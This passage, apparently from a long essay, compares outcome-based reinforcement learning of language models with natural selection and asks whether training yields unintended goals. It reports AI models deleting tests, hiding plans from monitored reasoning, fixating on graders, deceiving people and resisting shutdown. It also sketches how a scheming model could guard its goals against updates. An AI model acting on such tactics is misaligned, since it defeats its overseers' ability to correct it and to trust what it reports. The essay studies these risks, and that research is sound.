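DeepSeek tried a similar search for R1 and couldn't make repeated improvement work. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but this could trap the model among mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also struggled to train a value model accurate enough to guide each step.

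### When the extra bits mislead

More bits of feedback help only if they reflect what the developer wants, and optimisation tends to exploit the cases where they don't. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which training against a learned reward model eventually lowered the score from a more trusted reward model. In R1's second round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used rewards from learned preference models for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

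A judge can look safer in tests before training than it proves to be during training. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested two judges on the original model's medical answers, the weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3 percent of criteria and the stronger one 4.8 percent. During training across both subjects, the weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the stronger one. Training had made the model more likely to produce answers that exploited the weak judge's mistakes, so developers need to keep testing a judge as the model changes.

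One way to limit the damage is to let the outcome determine the direction of the update and use denser feedback only to distribute credit. In CoCA, the change in token probabilities can move credit within an answer but can't turn a failed criterion into a success. If that change is a poor guide, credit goes to the wrong tokens, but the model has much less to gain from exploiting it. This protection still depends on the judge that decides whether each criterion was met.

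A plain outcome reward is still the better choice when a program can check the result reliably, attempts take little compute and the model already succeeds fairly often. At a pass rate of 30 percent, 94 percent of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, so nearly every group is useful. When successes are rare, feedback that explains failures is much more useful. Outcome rewards also leave the model free to find methods its developers wouldn't have thought to reward. DeepSeek left human demonstrations out of R1-Zero's training partly because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration.

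### Whether denser feedback narrows the motives

Denser feedback can rule out some motives that a pass-or-fail result can't. Suppose a coding agent writes a special case to satisfy a faulty test. The agent gets rewarded for passing, but a critique could point out that the user wanted a working program and a warning about the test. That critique would put an agent whose only goal is passing tests at a disadvantage.

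Lightman and colleagues argue that step-by-step grading is safer than outcome grading because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. This holds only if the written reasoning determines what the model does. In the OpenAI experiment with deleted tests, training against a monitor removed the plan to delete them from the model's written reasoning but didn't stop the deletions, and a process reward could likewise teach a model to hide its plans.

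No amount of feedback can rule out that an agent is motivated to please whoever provides it. Such an agent has a reason to satisfy tests, rubrics and critiques, and so does a schemer that needs good scores in order to be released. Richer feedback from many different graders can even favour both kinds of agent, as can varied tasks.

In distillation, the teacher's probabilities also reflect its own dispositions, which the student may pick up. Engels and Nanda traced unwanted traits in a Gemini model to the model that wrote its example answers, and such traits can also spread through token-by-token correction. A student will probably learn to be honest about faulty tests if its teacher is, but it may also learn to look good to graders from a teacher that has learned to do so, even if no grader ever scores the student's own work.

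## Measuring how fast natural selection gathers information

Natural selection, like reinforcement learning, works from a narrow signal. The number of offspring an organism leaves doesn't show which of its thousands of genes helped. Biologists have argued since the 1950s about how quickly information can build up in a species this way. Their estimates range from a small fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation, partly because they counted different things.

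### Comparing evolution with and without selection

Suppose many identical populations evolve under the same conditions. In half of them, genes affect who reproduces. In the other half only chance does, which biologists call neutral evolution. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define the information due to selection as the KL divergence of the first set of outcomes from the second:

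D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ ( ψ(u) / φ(u) )

where ψ(u) is the probability of outcome u with selection and φ(u) is its probability without. If selection settles which of the four DNA letters appears at each of n sites, D is 2n bits. Sites that chance has filled add nothing, however long the genome is.

The outcome can be an organism's DNA, its traits, or the make-up of the whole population. Take a gene with two versions, or alleles, that are equally common under neutral evolution. If selection makes the better one turn up in 90 percent of organisms, the information in the genotype is 1 − H(0.9), or 0.53 bits. Now suppose the better allele gives an animal dark fur 80 percent of the time and the other allele does so 20 percent of the time. Selection then raises the share of dark animals from 50 to 74 percent, so the information in the phenotype, meaning the visible trait, is only 0.17 bits. At the level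 of the population the figure is at least 0.53 bits, and it can be higher because selection also affects how varied each population is. In general,

D(population) ≥ D(genotype) ≥ D(phenotype)

so a limit on the information in the population also limits the other two.

### From selective deaths to one bit per generation

In 1957 J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, asked how many deaths it takes to replace one allele with another throughout a species. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane's Dilemma*, works through the calculation. Suppose a share q of the population carries the old allele, and these organisms leave 1 − s offspring for every one that carriers of the new allele leave. Selection then removes a share sq of the population in each generation. Over the whole replacement, in the simplest case of one gene copy per organism, the removals add up to

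−ln p₀

times the population size, where p₀ is the new allele's starting frequency. The strength of selection, s, drops out because stronger selection removes more organisms per generation but finishes sooner. An allele that starts in one organism out of 10,000 costs 9.2 times the population in deaths or failures to reproduce. The cost can be much higher in animals with two copies of each gene, where the old copy may mask the new one, and Haldane took 30 as typical. If selection can remove a tenth of each generation, a replacement uses up 300 generations' worth of selection.

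Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel* points out that −ln p₀ is also the surprise of the new allele in nats. For a starting frequency of one in 10,000, that is 9.2 nats, or 13.3 bits. The figure in bits is the number of times the frequency has to double to reach 100 percent.

The best-known limit comes from counting how many times selection can double an allele's frequency. Suppose each pair has four offspring and two survive to breed. If only offspring without a new allele die, the allele's frequency doubles. Half of the offspring survive, so selection supplies −log₂ 0.5, or one bit, just as it would if a developer kept the better half of a model's attempts. If a pair has 16 offspring and two survive, selection can supply three bits. It usually supplies less, because many deaths have nothing to do with genes. David MacKay, a physicist who wrote a textbook on information theory,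 credited this limit to Motoo Kimura, who by MacKay's account argued in 1961 that a species can gain at most one bit in the time it takes the population to double.

Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 by counting information in traits. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown, and halving the spread of body weights also adds a bit. Worden argued that if each pair has n offspring, this information can't grow by more than about log₂(n/2) bits per generation in the long run. That allows a few bits for the whole organism and typically a small fraction of a bit for any one part. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to the original paper, Worden (2022) maintains that the limit holds for species that reproduce sexually but concedes that the mathematics was not rigorous.

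### Why sex might raise the limit

MacKay disagreed in 1999. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about one bit per generation if variation comes from mutation alone, and on the order of √G bits if it comes from recombination in sexual reproduction.

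If a genome's 10,000 positions start out good or bad at random, organisms have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half averages about 5,040, so one round of selection gains about 40 good positions. Without recombination, copies of the best genomes soon take over, leaving little variation to select from. Recombination can bring together good positions from two parents in one child, which restores much of the spread, so the next round can gain almost as much.

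Worden objects that only someone who already knew which positions were good could count information this way. The definition by Hledík and colleagues avoids that problem, and they note that it agrees with MacKay's in important special cases. But it can give a very different figure for a single generation. After the first round, each position is good with a probability of about 50.4 percent, and the KL divergence over all 10,000 positions is only 0.46 bits. The gain then accelerates, because for small shifts the divergence grows with the square of the shift. In a very large population with free shuffling, nearly every position would be good after roughly 250 generations, for a total of 10,000 bits, or about 40 per generation. MacKay's conclusion therefore also holds under this measure.

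Worden mainly objects to treating fitness as a sum. A protein works only if its whole sequence folds properly, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing, so fitness is more like a product. As a more realistic case, Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2 percent. By chance, one organism in 16 has the right version of the first stage. That version takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, and then the next stage can begin. All ten stages take about 1,300 generations, which is a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

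The total is slow because the stages run one after another, and Worden sees no way for sex to speed this up. If the ten improvements helped independently, however, recombination would let them spread at the same time, and the 40 bits could accumulate in little more than 130 generations. So the dispute is mostly about how much the value of one gene depends on others. Interactions matter less than Worden suggests when many genes each have a small effect. According to Barton's *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?*, a standard model of such traits still works when genes interact, provided selection on each gene is weak compared with random drift. Worden's picture of dependent steps is more plausible for a complex new organ, though.

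### A bound for any kind of fitness

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that doesn't assume additive fitness. The information in the population can grow in one generation by at most

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection affects the choice of both parents. C is the cost of selection,

C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

where x_g is the share of the population with genotype g and w_g is that genotype's expected number of offspring divided by the population average. The angle brackets mean an average over the states the population might be in. C is itself a KL divergence. It measures how much the genotype of one parent, drawn with selection, differs from that of a parent drawn at random. If half the population has twice the average number of offspring and the other half has none, C is one bit.

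The one bit from the halving argument is for drawing a single parent. A new generation of N organisms with k parents each requires kN draws, and each could in principle supply information about something different. With 10,000 organisms, two parents each and one bit per draw, the limit is 20,000 bits per generation.

Strong selection on a single gene falls far short of that limit. Suppose one organism in an asexual population of 100 has a new allele, and only that organism may breed. The allele takes over in one generation, a gain of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The cost is also 6.6 bits, so the bound would have allowed a gain of 664. All 100 draws supplied the same information, much as eight guesses that end on the same symbol give a model no more information than one. Selection on a gene is most efficient when it is weak and changes the odds only slightly at each birth. It can then gain up to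 N bits per unit of cost, while the strongest selection gains one. Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden, who left chance out of their models, arrived at much stricter limits.

Weak selection on many genes can add up to much more information than it stores in any one gene. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 40 organisms had 1,000 genes with two alleles each, and every good allele raised fitness by 1 percent. Selection kept the good allele of a typical gene at a frequency of about 67 percent instead of 50, which amounts to 0.088 bits. The total over all the genes was 88 bits, at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. In similar simulations without recombination, populations kept less information at any given cost. Every gene contributed independently to the trait in these simulations, so they rely on much of the assumption that Worden rejects in MacKay's model, although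 the bound itself does not.

The bound is also only an upper limit. For an effective population of 10,000 (the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random drift) and a cost of 0.03 bits, it allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues, who made this calculation, think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

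### How much information a genome can keep

Copying errors destroy genetic information, so selection also has to keep removing harmful mutations. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, estimated how much information a mammal's genome could hold despite these mutations. Each harmful mutation, however mild, eventually causes about one death, because a milder one spreads further before it kills. Mammals make about one error per 100 million DNA letters copied, and Yudkowsky assumed that selection supplies about one bit per generation. He concluded that selection could maintain at most about 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter.

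Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, but it didn't give the expected result. In the simulation, each pair of parents had four children with randomly shuffled genes, and the fitter half of the population survived. Wei Dai rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information that selection could maintain scaled as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay and advised readers not to cite the calculation.

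A summary on LessWrong explains the flaw. Although one mutation may cause one death, that death can remove many other mutations too. If organisms carry m harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the worse half of the population carries about √m more than the better half, so removing the worse half lowers the average by about √m. A genome with G meaningful letters and an error rate of μ gains Gμ new mutations per generation. Gains and removals balance when Gμ is about √m, and since m can't exceed G, the genome can have up to about 1/μ² meaningful letters. At Yudkowsky's error rate that is 10¹⁶, far more than the 3 billion letters in the human genome. Reaching this limit requires every death to fall on the worse half, which never happens in nature. Hledík and colleagues report that the older limit, close to 1/μ, is still relevant to organisms that reproduce without recombination.

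Counting the letters that selection protects is also unreliable. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, put the protected share of the human genome at 7 percent or more. At two bits per letter, that is at least 49 megabytes, about twice Yudkowsky's limit. But they show that this method can fail badly, using a model genome of 5 million letters in which each letter's effect depends on all the others. Starting from a random sequence, evolution gets stuck after about 17 beneficial mutations because any single change would then lower fitness. Selection now protects every letter, so the count gives 10 million bits, yet nearly the whole sequence is still random. The example also supports part of Worden's case, since strong interactions between genes limited how far selection could improve the genome.

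Peck and Waxman propose a measure they call reproductive information. Suppose someone knows how well each possible type of organism would reproduce in a given place, but has never heard of natural selection. Reproductive information is how much learning the theory would reduce this person's uncertainty about which organisms live there. Biologists can calculate it from traits as well as genes, so they could apply it to groups of organisms such as colonies. However, the calculation requires knowing the fitness of every type, which is rarely possible outside a model.

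### Selection and a training run in the same units

The definition by Hledík and colleagues also applies to reinforcement learning, where the counterpart of neutral evolution is a run in which a fair coin toss replaces every reward. Given an attempt, a real pass-or-fail reward differs from a coin toss by at most one bit. The reasoning behind the bound on selection then implies that the models produced by real rewards can differ from those produced by coin tosses by at most one bit per episode. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's ceiling of 5.3 million bits is in the same units as the limits on evolution.

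Nelson estimates that the human lineage has gone through at most 500,000 generations since it split from chimpanzees 4.5 to 13 million years ago. The table assumes 10,000 breeding adults and four births per pair, or 20,000 births per generation. The second column uses the halving argument, and the third uses the general bound with a cost of 0.03 bits.

| | Human lineage, one-bit limit | Human lineage, general bound | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
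|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 500,000 generations | 500,000 generations | 10,400 updates |
| Trials | 10 billion births | 10 billion births | 5.3 million episodes |
| Most bits per round | 1 | 600 | 512 |
| Most bits per trial | 0.00005 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Most bits in total | 500,000 | 300 million | 5.3 million |
| Time | up to 13 million years | up to 13 million years | at most 11 days, if on 512 chips |

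An update can carry 512 times as much information as a generation under the one-bit limit on selection, but slightly less than a generation under the general bound. The comparison under the general bound also depends heavily on the assumed value of C. If genes decided every death, C would be one bit, and the bound would allow one bit per birth, the same as for an episode. The comparison per unit of time depends much less on these assumptions. Even at 600 bits per generation, selection would gain only about 23 bits a year, while R1-Zero's rewards could carry almost half a million bits a day.

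Actual gains were probably far below these ceilings. At Haldane's rate of one replacement every 300 generations, the human lineage would have had about 1,700 replacements. Each determines one DNA letter, for a total of about 3,300 bits. R1-Zero's rewards also carried less information than their ceiling wherever pass rates were far from 50 percent.

A genome contains what selection has gathered since life began, so its counterpart is everything in R1-Zero's weights, including what came from pretraining. Even if Yudkowsky's figure of 25 megabytes (200 million bits) for the genome were right, it shouldn't be compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits. Human evolution since the split is a better match for a reinforcement learning run because both started from something that already worked.

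The number of DNA differences between species is also a poor guide to how much information selection has gathered. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 30 million DNA letters, which would be 60 million bits at two bits each. But most of those differences probably spread by chance, and neutral changes add nothing to the KL divergence. Nelson calls it biologically impossible for selection to have fixed them all one by one. That conclusion depends on Haldane's cost, and the general bound alone wouldn't rule out such a process.

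Dividing a species' total information gain by the number of generations can understate how much selection does. A well-adapted species may gain no information for a million years while selection removes harmful mutations in every generation. A training run has no copying errors to repair, although later updates can undo what the model learned from earlier ones.

Above all, the table counts every bit the same, but equal numbers of bits needn't mean equal changes in ability. The human lineage's bits cover resistance to disease, digestion, fertility, the shape of the pelvis and anything else that affected reproduction. As an illustration, Worden allots a tenth of a bit per generation to the nervous system, which would come to 50,000 bits since the split. R1-Zero's rewards nearly all concerned whether answers to problems were right.

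## Deciding how far the comparison with evolution holds

The upper limits on information for a reinforcement learning run and a stretch of human evolution are roughly similar, but that doesn't settle whether we should expect them to go wrong in the same way. The best-known argument that they will is about AI training in general, and outcome rewards change how well it applies.

### Selecting for children and getting ice cream

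Much of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rests on a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who want sweet food, sex and friends, which tended to lead to children in the environments where our ancestors lived. People later invented ice cream, artificial sweeteners and contraception, which let them satisfy some of these wants without having more children. Most people who learn how selection works still want the same things. Training an AI for a high score could likewise produce an AI that wants things that merely accompanied high scores. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the book as claiming that we can predict little about what a mind will want in other conditions from how it was selected or trained.

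The timing strengthens the argument. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky points out that farming didn't break the link between human wants and reproduction, although it arrived some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human ability. Contraception came much later, in a burst of technology too fast for natural selection to keep up with. An AI might similarly behave well through a long period of growing ability and go wrong only when it gains new options.

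*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, justifies looking at evolution on the grounds that it is the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. A single case is weak evidence for a forecast, but it is enough to refute the rule that selecting for something produces a mind that wants it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by critics at the AI company Mechanize, objects that the book offers no theory that data could refute. This is a reasonable objection to the forecast, but it doesn't affect the counterexample.

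### A learner whose learning dies with it

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution and AI training optimise different things. (A sharp left turn is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well.) An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass on. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which selection takes one small step.

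Human culture changed this by letting people pass on part of what they learned. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Pope thinks this explains the sudden rise in human abilities. AI developers have no comparable untapped source of progress, because they already spend most of their computing power on training one large model directly.

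The same reasoning applies to wants. Genes build a brain that finds sugar rewarding, and a child who eats ice cream learns to like it. In Pope's terms, an ancient hunter-gatherer and a modern person are therefore separate training runs of one design on different data. The worry about AI concerns a single trained system that meets new situations, so the use of contraception is a poor measure of how badly a trained model will generalise.

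Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every comparison with the past, since the mechanism always differs in some way. This objection supports using evolution as a counterexample, but not using it to predict how suddenly or how badly training will go wrong, because those predictions depend on the mechanism.

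Pope also lists what a developer would have to do to repeat the human case:

- build an inner learner whose own objective makes no mention of human values
- give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process gets
- let it run without supervision.

In 2023 hardly any training looked like this, but long reasoning has since brought it somewhat closer. A batch of 512 episodes with a million tokens each contains about 500 million tokens of thinking and acting for a single update, compared with Pope's 1.2 billion steps for one brain. But the update changes the same model that did the thinking, and it directly adjusts the probabilities of the tokens in which the model thought. Evolution doesn't update the genome on an organism's thoughts in this way. An agent that learned for months from notes it wrote to itself, with nobody checking what it had become, would be a closer match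 to evolution.

### The two processes side by side

| | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning on outcomes | Effect on the argument from evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per trial | At most 0.00005 to 0.03 per human birth | At most 1 per episode, plus what an agent reads | Strengthens it slightly, since both signals are narrow |
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the shuffling of genes | Attempts by a model that has read human text | Weakens it considerably |
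| What passes on | Genes, and almost nothing an animal learned | The trained weights themselves | Weakens it considerably |
| Credit | Whole organisms reproduce or don't | A gradient for every parameter, with one score per attempt | Weakens it somewhat |
| Starting point | An ape with no concept of genes | A model with concepts of honesty, cheating and grading | Weakens it considerably while runs stay short |
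| Designers | None | People who choose the tasks and can retrain the model | Weakens it somewhat |
| Foresight | None until people discovered selection | The model can reason about its grader during training | Strengthens the worry considerably, by a route evolution lacked |

Outcome rewards make the most difference in the first row. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress that gradient descent learns far more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection adds to genes in a thousand generations. That is true of pretraining, but with outcome rewards, whether an update can carry more information than a generation of selection depends on which limit on selection is right.

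The next two rows list differences between evolution and reinforcement learning that remain however narrow the signal gets. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, while a model's attempts draw on a vast number of solutions people wrote down. A gene can affect what someone wants only by changing how a brain grows and learns, but a training update changes the model's behaviour directly.

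Per-parameter credit supports Pope's argument less than it seems to, because the direction of each update still comes from the score. Gradient descent can remove a bad behavior without a lucky mutation, but only if that behavior lowers the score.

### Whether reward selects or motivates

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* points out that in the usual training set-up, the model never receives its reward as an input and starts each attempt with no memory of the last. The essay compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest, without ever giving a dog a biscuit. On this view, reward selects parameters, and nothing in the procedure guarantees a model that wants reward. It is then unsurprising that the agent ran to the right instead of towards the coin, because the rewards had selected equally for both habits.

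Dog breeding is a good analogy for the score but a poor one for the gradient, because a breeder needn't know anything about why a dog sits. A closer analogy would be a surgeon who records a dog's brain while it sits, adjusts the brain to make sitting more likely, and wipes the dog's memory.

Alex Turner made a similar case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose an AI gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Its thoughts at that moment probably concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those thoughts. Later it may realise that pressing the reward button would also produce reward. But it has no history of acting for the sake of reward, and it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so could turn it into an AI that no longer clears up rubbish. Turner, too, uses evolution as a counterexample. Selection for genetic fitness didn't produce people who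 pursue it, so selection for reward needn't produce AIs that pursue reward.

In the original essay, Turner asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. In 2025 Turner added that a pretrained language model can have such thoughts from the beginning, and that training may well reinforce them. Turner still considers the question empirical. The best evidence so far is that OpenAI's o3 gave increasing weight to its grader's preferences as training went on.

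"Selection" therefore describes what the training program does, and "incentive" may describe how the resulting model behaves. Evolution offers no precedent for a creature that understood selection while selection was shaping it. Our ancestors' wants evolved long before anyone knew about natural selection, whereas a language model can know how training selects behavior before it receives its first reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model's exact goal matters too, because a model that seeks reward for its next action may be less likely to try to take over than one that seeks reward for the whole episode, even if the two usually behave alike.

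Foresight also makes the timing of updates important. Suppose someone has a genetic taste for raspberries and wants people to eat as many as possible. Because of natural selection, this person should have many children, who will tend to share the taste. They should also avoid addictive drugs, because learning within their lifetime could replace the taste with a craving. Some researchers liken updates at the end of an episode to evolution and continual updates to learning within a life. If updates come at the end of an episode, a model that wants to preserve its goal should earn as much reward as it can. If updates are continual, it should earn reward only for acting on values it wants to keep, even if this lowers its score.

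Outcome-based training of language models matches the first case in timing, because the weights stay fixed until the episode ends. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* makes the related point that deep learning in general separates training from use in a way that human learning doesn't. But the update also reinforces each token of a successful attempt, including any reasoning about goals. A scheming model would therefore have reason both to score well and to rehearse its goal while doing so.

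### Whether evolution failed at all

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* rejects the premise that human evolution was a failure. Humans have more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. The essay argues that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out this way, and we find none. Some people also consciously plan for descendants, as noble families did when they worried about bloodlines.

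Readers objected that selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, whatever happens to the species. A gene that gave its carriers slightly more children than their neighbours would spread through the whole species, even if every copy lowered everyone's fertility and the species then died out. By this standard people do fail, since many know they could have more children and choose not to.

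For AI, people's use of contraception is more relevant evidence than human population size, because a developer needs to know what a model will do once it has new options. Population size shows that imperfect wants can serve reproduction very well for a long time. Selection can still respond to contraception, because people who want more children will tend to leave more descendants. Developers can correct a model much faster, as long as they notice the problem and the model doesn't resist.

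Both sides of this exchange overlook a difference that outcome rewards make important. Human evolution shows only one gap, between what was selected for and what humans want, because natural selection has no intentions. AI training has a second gap, between the reward and what the developers meant it to encourage. The first gap appears to have narrowed as o3 became more attentive to its grader, but this brought the model no closer to what its developers wanted. A model that cared only about reward would still be dangerous, even though it would refute the analogy.

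Unlike evolution, dog breeders have intentions, and *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes breeding as the fairer comparison. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and the environment they live in, much as developers choose tasks and rewards. Dogs have lower baseline levels of a stress hormone than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds rarely attack people unprompted. The essay predicts that gradient descent will work better than breeding because a model, unlike a dog's genes, can represent what people want, though it acknowledges that a superintelligent dog might decide to replace humanity with better owners.

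Tigers show the limits of this reassurance. Their orange coats are conspicuous to us but hide them well from their prey, which can't easily tell orange from green. Hunting put no pressure on how the coats looked to anyone else. Similarly, rewards shape only what the grader can detect. Breeders have had the same trouble with pugs, which developed breathing problems along with the flat faces the breeders wanted.

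Developers can inspect a model far more closely than a breeder can inspect a dog, but *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* warns that having a model's weights is far from understanding them. Being able to intervene helps most with faults somebody has already noticed.

### From a narrow channel to unintended goals

Outcome rewards and natural selection are both narrow signals, and a narrow signal leaves other factors to determine most of the result. Whether outcome-trained models will end up with goals as unforeseen as ours depends on what those factors are, so it can't be inferred from the narrowness of the signals alone.

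Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the human genome's limited capacity made people nicer. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, which is too little for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. Our ancestors also had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when they could safely lie. Genes that made people care about honesty were a simple way to make them look honest. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate patterns, so such shortcuts are less necessary.

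Even if this is right, outcome rewards probably don't restore the pressure towards real honesty. The argument depends on the genome's limited capacity, whereas rewards limit only how much new information the model receives. At 2 bits per parameter, R1-Zero's weights could hold about 170 gigabytes, more than 200 times the capacity of the genome. Pretraining has already stored examples of honesty, flattery and fraud in the weights, and a few bits of reward are enough to favour one of them.

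The starting point therefore matters most. *Human Values Are Contingent*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, suggests that sympathy grew out of a shortcut. Early humans could predict one another by using their own brains as models, and wincing when a rock lands on someone else's toe may be a side effect. An AI isn't built like a human, so it has to learn about people from the outside. It can learn to predict pain without sharing it, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

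Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, accepts that a model may understand a value without acting on it, but thinks that understanding the value makes acting on it more likely. Natural selection couldn't have made humans want genetic fitness itself, because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in its training, so later training can build motives around those concepts. Carlsmith adds that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have so far mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task, rather than in pursuit of something alien.

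Rough arithmetic supports this for runs of today's size. Suppose each attempt follows one motive. Raising a motive's share of attempts from 1 percent to 50 percent is a change of 2.3 bits of KL divergence. Raising it from one in a billion to 50 percent takes 14 bits, which is still very little information. But a motive that rare would probably never appear in the 100 million episodes of Reflection's Beam, so rewards could not reinforce it. It is easy for rewards to promote a vice that is common in human writing, such as cheating to please an examiner, and much harder for them to promote a motive that no human has. The arithmetic leaves out motives that develop in small steps, each fairly likely once the previous one has taken hold.

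An AI with familiar vices could still be dangerous. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when the essay appeared, still expects advanced AIs to have somewhat strange motives. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on such AIs to turn down power once they are smarter than people. He is more hopeful about AIs that follow instructions, because they can tolerate some error. An image classifier can make mistakes that no person would make and still be reliable enough to use. But an AI that used great power to pursue its own long-term goals would need those goals to be almost exactly right.

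The advantage of starting from human text would shrink in much longer runs. A run of six billion episodes, 60 times as many as Beam's, could provide as many bits of information through its rewards as the human genome can store. The model could then move away from anything people have written through a long series of small steps, particularly if training did not penalise the distance.

Using less human data would have the same effect sooner. AlphaZero learned from its own games, and a general agent trained that way from random parameters would start with no human concepts, so its early behaviour would be much closer to blind variation. A milder version happens when developers train new models on text from earlier ones, as the spread of goblins showed. If those earlier models had been shaped mainly by rewards, each new one would start a little further from human writing. Reasoning that gradually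 became unreadable would add to the problem, since developers could no longer follow it.

Developers can watch for this shift with the same method used to test for new abilities. When a trained model does something unwanted, they can sample the base model thousands of times in the same situation. If the behaviour appears, the rewards have probably made a human habit more common. If it never appears, even when the prompt is changed, training may have created something that wasn't in the human text, and human evolution becomes a better guide to what could follow.
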